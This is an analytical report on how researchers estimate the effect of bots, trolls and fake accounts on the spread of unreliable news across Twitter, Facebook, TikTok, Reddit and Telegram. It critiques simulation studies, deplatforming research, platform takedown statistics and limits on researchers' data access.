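To measure how much bots and trolls increase the spread of unreliable news, researchers would have to know how much would have spread without them. Post counts don't show this, because someone who retweeted a bot's link might otherwise have retweeted the same link from a friend. In that case, the bot added only its own post. But the friend might also have got the link from a bot. To estimate the effect, researchers have deleted accounts in simulations and studied what happened when Twitter removed real ones.

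### Deleting accounts from a retweet network

Shao and colleagues built a network from the retweets that linked to low-credibility articles between 16 May and 7 November 2016, the day before the US election. It contained 630,368 accounts and 2.2 million connections between accounts and their retweeters. The researchers then deleted one account at a time, along with every retweet it had made or received, and measured how many retweets and distinct articles remained.

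The study compared several orders of deleting accounts. Starting with the most influential accounts, those retweeted most by others, reduced the spread fastest, and most of these accounts were unlikely to be bots. Starting with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of distinct articles. It also worked well for reducing total retweets, but only after more than 10% of the accounts were deleted. Starting with the accounts that retweeted most was less efficient at removing articles.

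The first strategy succeeds partly because researchers rank accounts by how many retweets they received and then delete those retweets, so the total is bound to fall quickly. Bot scores have no such built-in connection with the outcome, so the second-place result for removing accounts by bot score is more informative than its rank suggests.

However, 10% of the network is about 63,000 accounts. If only about 6% of the network's accounts were likely bots, as in the study's random sample, the simulation was already deleting accounts that the study classed as human by the time it greatly reduced the number of retweets. Deleting 10% of accounts at random would remove about 19% of retweets on average, because a retweet disappears if either of the two accounts involved is deleted.

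Twitter's data create a bias in the other direction. Suppose a pundit posts an article, a bot retweets it, and a person sees the bot's retweet and retweets that. Twitter records both as retweets of the pundit. Deleting the bot therefore removes only the bot's own retweet, although the person might never have seen the article without the bot. As a result, removing a bot that mainly passes on other people's posts barely reduces the spread in this simulation.

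The simulation also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same. Some people who retweeted a bot would have found the article elsewhere, so deleting the bot would have achieved less than the simulation suggests. Others might have posted fewer links of their own if they had seen fewer, so it might have achieved more. It is impossible to tell from the network which effect is larger. Shao and colleagues concluded that bots were "critical in the diffusion network". That fairly describes the bots' position in the recorded retweets, but it goes too far as a claim about what would have happened without them.

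Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, partly avoided this problem by using a model from the study of infectious disease. In their model, each post about a false story makes further posts more likely. This effect is larger when the poster has more followers, and it fades as the story ages. Removing an account therefore also removes some of the later posts it would have prompted. They fitted the model to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 US election.

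They then removed 1,504 accounts that had posted about these stories but were no longer available in late January 2021. The model's total number of posts fell by 30%, about as much as if every user had become 10% less likely to share misinformation. But the published 89% interval for this estimate, 10.2% to 22.7%, does not include it. An 89% interval has to contain the median, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The removed accounts were also not a sample of bots. Some had hundreds of thousands or millions of followers, and some owners may have deleted their accounts themselves.

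### A model of fake accounts and limited attention

Researchers can build an artificial platform and add fake accounts to it, instead of deleting accounts from a record of real posts. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, using an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple "agents" follow rules and affect one another.

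The model starts with 10,006 real Twitter accounts and the links between them, taken from data collected in June 2017. Each follows about 180 others. The researchers had excluded likely bots, and they added about 500 fake accounts, or 5% of the number of real ones. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. An agent either writes a new message or reshares one from its feed, with equal probability.
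2. The message appears in the feeds of the agent's followers.
3. Each feed keeps only the 15 most recent messages, so new ones push out old ones.

The limited feed represents limited attention. When an agent reshares, the chance that it picks a particular message m is

P(m) = appeal × engagement × recency / (the sum of the same product over all messages in the feed)

Engagement is the number of times the accounts an agent follows have shared the message. A message shared by three of those accounts is three times as likely to be picked as an equally appealing and recent message shared by only one.

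Every message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which has no direct effect on whether agents share it. Messages from real accounts mostly have high quality, while those from fake accounts always have a quality of 0. When the simulation settles, the researchers calculate the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds and divide it by the average in a simulation without fake accounts.

The fake accounts can use three tactics. They can gain followers among real users, which Truong and colleagues call infiltration. They can flood the network by sharing a message up to 64 times, which inflates its engagement. They can also make their messages more appealing, until every message has the maximum appeal.

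| Tactic | Chance that a real user follows a given fake account | Quality compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | Less than 50% |
| Maximum flooding | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Maximum appeal | 1% | About 70% |
| Infiltration with maximum flooding or maximum appeal | 10% | 40% |
| All three at their maximum | 10% | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that gaining followers is the most harmful tactic, and that fake accounts can do great damage "by inducing only a small fraction of the community into following them". The 10% setting is less modest than this suggests, because with 500 fake accounts the average real user follows 50 of them, more than a fifth of all the accounts that user follows. By contrast, most respondents in the survey of American Twitter users in 2016 did not follow any Russian trolls.

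In the simulation, quality falls by more than half when about a fifth of the accounts in a user's feed are fake. The loss beyond the fake accounts' own share comes from real users, who reshare the bad messages and so push good ones out of other people's feeds. Bots could therefore have a larger effect than a count of their posts would suggest.

In the model, fake accounts did less harm when their followers were mostly popular users than when their followers were random, although Shao and colleagues had suggested that bots gain by targeting popular users. Bad messages piled up in the same few feeds, where they competed with one another, and most other users saw fewer of them. This comparison keeps the total number of followers fixed, but a real operator might find a thousand ordinary followers much easier to get than a thousand famous ones, or might need only one celebrity to repeat a story.

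Some of the model's settings come from data, including the balance between new posts and reshares, the length of the feed and how quickly people lose interest in a message. The settings for the fake accounts are much less certain. The 5% share is a rough estimate of how common bots were on Twitter. Truong and colleagues had no measurements of how many real users follow fake accounts, how much more appealing the fakes' messages are, or how much flooding typically raises engagement, so they tried wide ranges of values. The ranking of the tactics depends on those ranges because it compares the tactics with each set to the top of its range.

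The model also leaves out recommended posts from accounts that a user does not follow, which made up roughly half of the candidates for X's feed in 2023. These could make followers less important, and engagement more important, than in the model. Real users can also unfollow an account that posts rubbish, and platforms can suspend it, but neither happens in the simulation. The results are best read as evidence that a modest number of fake accounts could lower the quality of everyone's feed, not as an estimate of how often they do.

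Törnberg and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models could simulate the users, so that agents would react to what a message says instead of choosing by a fixed formula. Truong and colleagues cite this as a possible improvement. It would make the agents' choices richer, but it would not supply the missing numbers about fake accounts. Researchers would also have to check that the models share and ignore posts in the same proportions as people do.

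### The removals of January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, Twitter permanently suspended Trump's account and began removing others. Within days it had suspended more than 70,000 accounts that it said were mainly devoted to spreading QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory. A removal on this scale is better evidence of the effect of removing accounts than any simulation, because the remaining users could react however they liked.

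In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the effects of Twitter's account removals after the January 6 insurrection. They followed more than 500,000 Twitter users active between June 2020 and February 2021 and counted their links to misinformation sites. *Deplatforming Right-Wing Extremists on Twitter Following the January 6 Insurrection*, a talk abstract by co-author Esterling (2022), describes the method as a sharp regression discontinuity design. Researchers using this design fit one trend to the days before a cut-off date and another to the days after it, then measure the jump between them.

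*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the share of posts with links to misinformation dropped sharply after Twitter suspended accounts. Part of the drop came from the suspended accounts, which could no longer post. Their followers also reshared less misinformation, and some other users who had regularly spread it left Twitter voluntarily. George Washington University's *New Study Finds Banning Fake News Traffickers Online Improved Public Discourse* reports that the number of panel members who shared QAnon content fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

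A regression discontinuity shows the effect of a removal only if nothing else changed abruptly at the same time, and in this case several other things did. The riot had shocked many of Trump's supporters, and Congress had just confirmed Joe Biden's victory, so there was less reason to share claims that might overturn it. News of the attack also filled Twitter, and more ordinary news posts would lower the percentage of posts that linked to misinformation even if the number of such posts stayed the same. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably separate the size of the removal's effect from the effects of these events.

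The removal still very likely reduced misinformation on Twitter to some extent, because the suspended accounts had posted a lot of it and could no longer post. Misinformation had also stayed at a fairly high level from the November election until 6 January, so the drop did not just continue an earlier decline. The effect on the remaining users is harder to establish, since the riot could have changed their behaviour even without the suspensions.

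In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) tried to separate the effect of Twitter's removals from the effect of the news at the time by comparing Twitter with Reddit, whose users had been exposed to the same news but not to the removals. They matched 1,778 Twitter accounts, whose owners had answered a survey during the 2020 election, with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before the removals. They then measured how far left or right the news sites each group linked to were.

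The Twitter users' links became more extreme immediately after the removal, by about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, then moved back towards the centre over the following year. On Reddit, links immediately became less extreme and the longer-term trend did not change. This difference suggests that the news alone does not explain what happened on Twitter. But Reddit has different users and is organised around communities, so the same news might have affected links there differently.

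These results do not contradict the fall in misinformation, because how extreme a site is does not determine how accurate it is. They do undermine the assumption that other users behave as before once accounts are removed. Earlier research also challenges this assumption. *Suspensions of prominent accounts minimally impact platform engagement*, whose title states its main finding, cites a case study by Jhaver and colleagues in which followers of suspended Twitter users tweeted less, and less toxically, afterwards.

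### Whether other accounts filled the gap

Most of the evidence from January 2021 covers only a few weeks. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues followed tweets about COVID vaccines until December 2022. They sorted accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom, used earlier data to forecast each community's share of the tweets, and compared the forecasts with the actual shares.

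After the removal, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community that included Trump's account were 86% lower than forecast. From March 2021 onwards, however, the odds were higher than forecast for two neighbouring communities, 3.6 times as high for right-wing influencers and 2.7 times as high for right-wing commentators. Both groups also got more retweets per follower than forecast and linked to less reliable sites than before.

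If other accounts took over from the suspended ones, a simulation that simply deletes accounts will exaggerate the benefit of removing them. But Broniatowski and colleagues avoid saying that the removal caused the growth elsewhere, and they are right to be cautious. Vaccines became available to most Americans during this period and turned into a bitter political issue, which a forecast from earlier data could not anticipate. The figures are also shares of all vaccine tweets, so a community's share could rise because supporters of vaccination lost interest in the subject.

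From March 2021, Twitter also removed accounts more gradually, giving users who repeatedly posted false medical claims a series of warnings before suspending them. Broniatowski and colleagues compared Twitter's monthly counts of suspensions with activity in each community and again found no sign that removals worked as intended. This evidence is limited because Twitter would suspend more accounts in months when people posted more false claims, which would make suspensions look useless or harmful even if they were helping.

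Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that the *Nature* paper was methodologically strong but that people consistently move to services such as Telegram and Gab after account removals. Misinformation may therefore fall less across the internet than on Twitter.

### Bots or people

Twitter suspended the 70,000 accounts for what they posted and did not say how many were automated. It did say that in many cases one person had operated a large number of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter blocks 70,000 QAnon accounts after U.S. Capitol riot* (2021), so well under 70,000 people lost accounts. Someone with twenty accounts might run them with software, but might also log in to each by hand or keep spares in case of suspension. Some of the suspended accounts clearly belonged to real people, including prominent conservative activists.

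The removal is thus evidence about what happens when a platform suspends many committed spreaders of misinformation at once, along with the president they supported, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from bots. Trump alone had more than 80 million followers, and the simulation by Shao and colleagues gives some reason to expect that removing influential people would matter more than removing bots.

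X's August 2026 takedown suited the question better because X selected the accounts for being fake. However, the posts that Linvill traced reached so few people that there was hardly any spread to prevent.

A platform could get a much clearer answer by randomly choosing which of the bots it detects to suspend immediately and which to suspend a month later, then comparing how widely the links each group had been sharing spread during that month. It would have to leave known bots running for the month, and the results would cover only the bots it had detected.

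## What is known about Facebook and other platforms

Outsiders know much less about fake accounts on Facebook than about those on Twitter, although Facebook has several times as many users. Most of the evidence comes from Meta, Facebook's owner, which decides what to count and what to publish. Some of the rest came from leaks and a former employee. Meta also worked with academics on a large study of the 2020 US election.

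### How Facebook differs from Twitter

On Twitter, anyone could follow a public account without its owner's approval. Facebook friendships are mutual, so a fake profile gains a friend only when somebody accepts a request, and a profile without friends has hardly any audience. Operators therefore rely on Pages and Groups. A Page is a public profile for a business, organisation or public figure. Anyone can follow it, and visitors cannot see the personal accounts its administrators use to log in. A Group is a community in which a member's post can reach people who are not the member's friends.

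Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes operations that used Pages and Groups. One network, run from France and Spain, used fake profiles, some apparently bought from account farms, to administer Pages with local branding. It attracted real followers with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then posted political material to the same people. An Iranian network posted in the Groups of local activists in Africa. During New York City's mayoral campaign, automated accounts run from Israel posted in local Groups and wrote comments.

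Facebook's design also hides how a post spreads. Outsiders can see how many times people shared a public post, but no public record shows who passed it to whom. Twitter's API, by contrast, named accounts that had retweeted a tweet. Many Facebook users share posts only with friends, and only members can read posts in private Groups.

A detector built for Twitter would lack most of its inputs on Facebook. The ratio of followers to accounts followed, which helped Botometer to spot fake followers, is uninformative when every friendship is mutual. If most of a profile's posts are private, the gaps between its public posts are a poor measure of how often the person posts. Facebook also has no direct equivalent of the network of retweets and mentions.

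Botometer was trained on labelled Twitter accounts, so even with a substitute for each feature, it would need retraining on labelled Facebook accounts. Its error rates on Facebook would be unknown until somebody tested it there. In many cases it would also score the wrong thing, because a Page can look like a normal local news outlet while its hidden administrator is a fake profile abroad. Elmas lists newer detectors for messaging apps and video platforms, but researchers would still need Facebook data.

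### Meta's count of fake accounts

Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for that half-year. Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. PPC Land (2026), citing an advertising trade body's tally of Meta's data, puts the total for the whole year at about 3.5 billion, which is more than the number of people who use Facebook.

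Such a total is possible because many of these accounts exist very briefly. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company often detects them within minutes of their creation. If accounts appear and disappear at a steady rate, the number present at any moment is

accounts present = accounts created per day × average lifetime in days

In the fourth quarter, Meta removed about 12 million accounts a day. About 83,000 of them would have been present at any moment if each had lasted ten minutes, and about 84 million if each had lasted a week. The number of removals is therefore not a measure of how many fake accounts were present at once, and it excludes those that Meta did not find.

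An increase in removals is also hard to interpret. Meta does not count attempts that it blocks at sign-up, so removals may rise because its filter lets more fake accounts through, because people make more attempts, or because Meta detects more of the accounts that get in. Removals rose by 59% between the two quarters. The estimated share of fake accounts rose from 4% to 5%, but these figures are rounded, and the unrounded estimate could have grown by anything from almost nothing to more than half.

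Many fake accounts have nothing to do with unreliable news. Meta's definition includes a personal profile made for a business or a pet, and it says that many fake accounts exist for profitable spam. In 2026 Meta disabled more than 575,000 accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing. It believes the operator was letting them age so they would look more legitimate when scammers used them. With so little behaviour to analyse, Meta relied on signs such as registration patterns and impossible Hindi names, including one made up of two consonants repeated three times each. Outsiders could have seen the names, but not the registration data.

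Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) says that the company found 99.9% of the fake accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before anyone reported them. This figure leaves out the fake accounts that nobody found, so it does not measure recall, the share of all fake accounts that were detected. If Meta found 999 accounts itself, users reported one and another 10,000 went undetected, the figure would still be 99.9%.

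The estimated share of fake accounts is a better guide to prevalence because Meta bases it on a review of sampled accounts, much as Twitter did. But Meta's reviewers apply Meta's definition to data that nobody else can see. Social Media Today reports that Meta long gave the share as 5%, then lowered it to 3% of monthly users in early 2025 and raised it to 4% in the next quarter. Comparing these figures with those for late 2025 requires care, because the later ones refer to daily users. A fake account used every day carries more weight in a daily figure than in a monthly one, so the apparent rise from 3% to 5% may partly reflect the switch from monthly to daily users.

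In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, meaning roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. This average covers enforcement in general, so it does not show how often Meta mistakes a real person's account for a fake one.

### Meta's takedown reports

Takedown reports cover far fewer accounts but in much more detail. Meta removes networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour regardless of what they post. By August 2026 it had traced such networks to 81 countries, including 53 to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. These totals exclude undetected networks, so they cannot show which country runs the most.

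Meta usually gives the number of accounts that followed a network, as in these cases from its August report:

| Origin and main targets | Facebook and Instagram accounts removed | Pages removed | Largest following reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: France, the UK and others | 1,259 | 4 | 248,000 on Instagram |
| France and Spain: France and several African countries | 14 | 24 | 184,200 for Pages |
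| Iran: United States | 35 | None listed | 79,400 on Instagram |
| Russia: Hungary | 6 | 4 | 15,200 for Pages |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria: Europe and the US | 88 | None listed | 500 on Instagram |
| Russia: France | 15 | 9 | 200 for Pages |

The network from France and Spain had 14 accounts and hundreds of thousands of followers, while the one from Ukraine and Bulgaria had six times as many accounts but only 500 followers. Follower counts are only a rough guide to audience, however. In the Israeli network, clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments on the main accounts' posts, which made those posts look popular and could help them reach more people. Meta believes its operators worked for several clients.

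As with the Internet Research Agency, a search for links to low-credibility sites would miss much of this material. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, now mainly runs advertisements with a short text over an image and no link. Another Russian network promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, and ran surveys on whether Americans liked him.

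Meta says its systems usually block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. That may well be true, but confirming it would require Meta's own records of what it blocked and what it showed, and the company has some incentive to present its defences as effective. Meta also publishes technical indicators from its investigations, which other researchers can use to look for the same operators elsewhere.

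Every network described in the August report used generative AI in some form, if only for profile pictures. Meta still found them through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, which fits the earlier evidence on coordination.

### The leaked study of troll farms

One of the few measurements of how many people saw Facebook Pages run by deceptive operators comes from an internal company study. Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, wrote it in October 2019. Karen Hao reported its findings in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2021, in an article titled *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook before 2020 election*.

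Allen found that operators in Kosovo and Macedonia ran about 15,000 Pages with mostly American audiences. Pages run by troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month, three quarters of whom did not follow any of the Pages. The troll-farm Pages aimed at Christian Americans, counted as one Page, had a larger reach than any other Page for that audience. The same was true of those aimed at African Americans. Many operators copied posts that had already been popular elsewhere. Allen blamed Facebook's ranking system, which showed people these posts because others had reacted to them.

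If Allen was right, the operators needed few bots, because they supplied posts that real people liked and Facebook's software showed those posts to an audience. Some people who did not follow the Pages presumably saw the posts because friends shared or commented on them, but that would also be amplification by real users.

The study has an advantage over all outside research on Facebook because Allen could use internal data on both the operators and the audience. Its headline number is easy to misread because it includes anyone who saw one copied joke in a month and does not show how much of the material was false. Many of the operators wanted advertising income, so not all of them fit this report's definition of trolls, and they were not all part of one campaign. Facebook replied that it had since created new teams and policies and had acted against such networks.

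### What Sophie Zhang disclosed

Sophie Zhang worked at Facebook as a data scientist from 2018 until the company fired her in September 2020. BuzzFeed News published parts of her farewell memo that month, and she gave *The Guardian* a fuller account in April 2021. She had found that politicians and their supporters in several countries were faking popular support on Facebook, and that the company was slow to stop them.

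The clearest case was in Honduras, where an administrator of President Juan Orlando Hernández's Page also controlled hundreds of other Pages that looked like ordinary people's profiles. Facebook let Pages like and comment on posts, so the administrator could use them to show support for the president. During six weeks in 2018, nearly four in five of the users who liked his posts were fake. Zhang reported the network that summer, but Facebook took almost a year to remove it. Meta's list of its takedowns (2024) includes Honduras under July 2019.

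In Azerbaijan, a similar network of thousands of Pages left abusive comments on the posts of opposition politicians and independent media. Facebook removed the network more than a year after Zhang first reported it.

Pages like these would not appear in Meta's count of fake accounts, because Meta counts accounts and Pages separately. An employee with a single real account can run hundreds of Pages. A detector that scored only personal profiles would also miss these Pages.

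Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities, but it did remove both networks, so the dispute is mainly about why the removals took so long. Her disclosures are good evidence that such abuse happened and could last for months after an employee reported it. They cannot show how common it was, because she found these cases by looking for a particular kind of fake engagement, often in her spare time.

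### The 2020 election study

The best evidence on how misinformation spread on Facebook comes from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. Meta's employees worked with the raw data, while the academics had the final say over the content of the papers. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election* (2024), González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues studied about 1 billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021.

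The researchers built a diffusion tree for each post, with the original post as the root and each reshare branching off from the copy that the user reshared. Twitter's public data did not allow this because it credited every retweet to the original author. With Facebook's internal records, the researchers could tell whether a million people had seen a post because one large Page published it or because users had passed it along a chain of friends.

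Most posts on Facebook spread mainly through Pages, which can reach many followers at once. Misinformation depended more on a small number of very active users, who passed it from person to person in long chains. It spread more slowly than other content but still reached millions of people. On Twitter, Vosoughi and colleagues had found that false claims spread faster than true ones.

Moderation may explain much of this contrast. Facebook's penalties for repeatedly sharing misinformation mainly targeted Pages and Groups, which left individual users freer to pass it on. González-Bailón and colleagues think this probably made person-to-person sharing more important for misinformation. The long chains may therefore reflect Facebook's rules in 2020 more than how false claims spread without moderation.

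The spread of misinformation also fell sharply when Facebook moderated more aggressively around the election. The timing supports the idea that moderation worked, but the news was changing at the same time, as it was during Twitter's removals in January 2021.

In another paper from the collaboration, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), González-Bailón and colleagues examined the political news available to 208 million American users, the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they reacted to. Pages and Groups separated conservative and liberal audiences more than friends did. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false circulated in a part of Facebook with an almost entirely conservative audience.

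The two papers can both be right, because the first measures how posts travelled and the second measures whose feeds they reached. A Page or Group can gather people with similar views and supply a story, and a few active users can then spread it further.

Neither paper identified inauthentic accounts, so although they show that a minority of users mattered a great deal, they do not show whether bots or trolls were among them. The small number of active users could include trolls who convincingly posed as American adults, as well as ordinary enthusiasts like the supersharers on Twitter. Meta would have been better placed than anyone to try to tell them apart, because it held login and device data.

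The collaboration also tested amplification directly by removing reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for three months (Guess and colleagues, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, 2023). These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political opinions did not detectably change. Because the experiment removed all reshares, it cannot show the effect of removing only those by fake accounts.

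### 126 million people and 288 million views

After the 2016 election, Facebook said that 126 million of its users could have seen content from the Russian Internet Research Agency. Twitter said that people had viewed the agency's content 288 million times. Eady and colleagues point out that the companies did not measure the same thing.

| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 126 million | 288 million |
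| Unit | People who could have seen something | Views |
| Period | About two years | 1 September to 15 November 2016 |

Facebook's figure of 126 million users cannot be converted into views because it does not include how many posts each person saw. Twitter's total comes to about 26.5 million views a week. Facebook's would be only 1.2 million a week if each user saw one post in two years, and about 61 million if each saw 50. The two platforms would be equal at about 22 posts per Facebook user, and the published figures cannot show whether the real average was above or below that.

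Converting Twitter's views into a number of people does not help either, because the result depends on how many posts the average viewer saw. It would be 144 million people if the average was two posts and 14.4 million if it was 20. An average would also hide how concentrated the exposure was.

The figures are even harder to compare because they cover different periods. Twitter's figure covers the end of the campaign, when the agency was especially active, while Facebook's includes much quieter months. Twitter also later found more of the agency's accounts but did not publish a new view count, so 288 million is probably too low.

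Eady and colleagues compare the platforms more fairly by estimating the number of people potentially exposed on each. They estimate that at least 32 million Americans were potentially exposed on Twitter over eight months. Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users, and 32 million × 3.5 is 112 million, close to the estimate of 126 million for Facebook. They therefore suggest that the campaign had a similar reach on both platforms relative to their size. This is a reasonable rough check, but the two estimates cover different periods, and they count a person who could have seen one post the same as one who could have seen a thousand.

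Allen's 140 million is more comparable to Facebook's 126 million, since both count people on the same platform. By that measure, troll-farm Pages reached more Americans in a month of 2019 than the Russian agency had reached in about two years. But reaching people with copied jokes is different from reaching them with political propaganda, and neither number measures how much each person saw.

### TikTok

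Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*, reports that TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and stopped the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. These figures have the same weakness as Meta's. Meta also leaves blocked sign-ups out of its count, so its figure isn't comparable with the sum of TikTok's two numbers, which includes them.

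Outside researchers have begun to look for coordination on TikTok. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), Luceri and colleagues analysed 793,000 videos about the 2024 US election. They linked accounts that posted at the same times, reused captions or videos, or used the same hashtags in the same order, then searched for dense clusters. The clusters included accounts that promoted the same political messages and others that copied material in split-screen videos with AI-generated voices.

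Some, but not all, of the methods for detecting coordination on Twitter also worked on TikTok. Comparing video transcripts was ineffective, as was tracking Duets and Stitches, which let users combine their own video with someone else's and might seem the closest equivalent of a retweet. Luceri and colleagues had no confirmed list of fake accounts to test the clusters against, so their study is better evidence that coordination can be detected on TikTok than that a particular share of its accounts is fake.

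### Reddit

Research on Reddit mostly covers bots that do not hide that they are automated. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) used two public projects that collect accounts to which Reddit users have replied "good bot" or "bad bot". They analysed everything posted by the 3,389 accounts with at least ten of these votes.

They sorted the bots into 18 types by features such as timing, vocabulary and topic. Some moderated discussions, some provided information when a user typed a command, and others posted about politics or games. The boundaries between the types are loose. They scored about 0.25 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1.

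The number of active bots on Reddit peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, before Reddit announced that it would charge for its API. Moderation became concentrated in one official Reddit program, AutoModerator, which has written more than 600 million comments since 2015. It is the busiest bot on Reddit if "bot" means any automated account, but the researchers left it out of most of their analysis.

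Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount covert, harmful bots, because operators may delete them before they collect ten votes. Bots that nobody recognises are also missing from the data. The accounts in the University of Zurich's persuasion experiment, for example, went unnoticed for months. The fall in the number of recognised bots is therefore not evidence that covert bots became rarer. The study also did not measure how much unreliable news either kind spread.

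### Telegram

On Telegram, a messaging app, administrators of public channels can broadcast posts to any number of subscribers, and many channels let readers comment. Bot and troll operators can therefore reach a popular channel's audience by commenting there, without building followings of their own.

Kireev and colleagues collected more than 17 million Telegram messages and comments for *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2025). They found two coordinated networks, one spreading pro-Russian propaganda and the other pro-Ukrainian, and real users replied to both. They also built a detector for propaganda accounts that compares an account's comment with the message it answers. It needs no profile history or network of followers, which suits Telegram because channel moderators see little of either.

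After a single message, the detector caught 97.6% of the propaganda accounts, 11.6 percentage points more than human moderators did. It did much better than most detectors did on unfamiliar Twitter accounts, but its task was narrower because the researchers were looking for networks with recognisable messages in a known conflict. The 97.6% measures recall, so it does not show what share of the flagged accounts were in fact propaganda accounts.

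A second investigation, *Digital occupation* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the company OpenMinds, identified 3,634 such accounts on Telegram channels serving the occupied parts of Ukraine. Between January 2024 and April 2025, they posted about 316,000 pro-Russian comments, or about 87 per account. Telegram shows view counts for a channel's posts but not for the comments below them, so the number of people who read the comments is unknown.

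## Why researchers cannot get comparable data

Twitter became the most studied platform because its data was free, not because its audience was large. X has about 115 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 259 million for Facebook and 417 million for YouTube, according to the companies' own figures in the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*.

Before 2023, anyone could register for free access to Twitter's API and collect profiles, follower lists and about 1% of public tweets in real time. From 2021, approved academics could also search the whole archive and download up to 10 million tweets a month. Everyone got the data in the same format, so one team could run another's detector on a new set of accounts. Botometer's developers and critics both relied on this access.

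The API also influenced which questions researchers asked. It supplied tweets and retweets but not views, so most studies measured posting and sharing. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS made a related point at a conference in September 2026, saying that what outsiders know about platforms mostly concerns their most active and visible users (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

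### What a study of amplification needs

To work out how much fake accounts add to the spread of a story, a researcher would need at least five kinds of record:

- **Complete posts.** In a small sample, most of the retweets that a post prompted are missing.
- **Sharing paths.** These show whether a person got a link from a bot or from a friend.
- **Account histories.** Operators rename accounts and delete old posts, so a profile seen today may hide what the account used to be.
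- **Removed accounts.** The accounts a platform suspends include many of those most likely to be fake.
- **View counts.** Without them, a post that nobody saw counts as much as one that a million people saw.

The table shows the most that outsiders have been able to get, including through programmes that require payment or approval.

| | Twitter before 2023 | X | Facebook | TikTok | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
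| Complete public posts | Yes | For a fee, or within quotas | Pages, Groups and larger profiles | Videos and comments, within quotas | Nearly all until 2023, restricted since |
| Sharing paths | Who retweeted, but not through whom | Same as Twitter | Number of shares | Mostly number of shares | Only links between copied posts |
| Account histories | Partly | Partly | Public posts | Public videos | Public posts and comments |
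| Removed accounts | Some networks | None published | Some, for selected researchers | Descriptions and totals | A few lists |
| View counts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No platform has offered all five. X is better than the old Twitter in one respect, because it has displayed view counts since December 2022. A researcher who could combine those counts with Twitter's old archive and its published lists of removed accounts would have much better evidence on amplification than anyone has had.

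Removed accounts are the hardest to study. Once a platform suspends an account, its posts normally disappear from research tools, so a team that collects data a month after an election misses many of the accounts it most wants to examine. Platforms used to give researchers copies of the networks they had taken down, which DiResta describes as common practice until politicians began to call the work censorship. X did not name the 200,000 accounts it removed in August 2026.

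### How free access ended

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its main tool for following public posts, in 2024. Elon Musk justified Twitter's decision partly by citing bots. He said scammers and manipulators were abusing the free API because it required neither payment nor proof of identity.

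Musk's argument had some merit, because software needs an API or a substitute to run thousands of accounts. But a platform can stop programs from posting and still let researchers read posts. Twitter did almost the reverse by keeping a free tier that let a program publish up to 1,500 tweets a month but read hardly any. This made the free tier more useful for running a small bot than for studying bots.

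As a result, Botometer lost its live data, and new detectors have few recent examples to train on. Cresci and colleagues point out that the accounts in a published dataset are usually a few years older than the dataset, and that many new detectors rely at least partly on obsolete examples. Researchers can't easily replace those examples with accounts from 2026 if they have to pay for every batch of posts.

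CrowdTangle never offered as much data as Twitter's API. Facebook bought the company behind it in 2016 and let journalists and academics use the tool. They could search posts by public Pages and Groups and see how many reactions each post had received, but not how many views. Meta complained that journalists therefore mistook the posts with the most reactions for the posts that the most people saw. The criticism was fair, but Meta could have fixed the problem by adding view counts.

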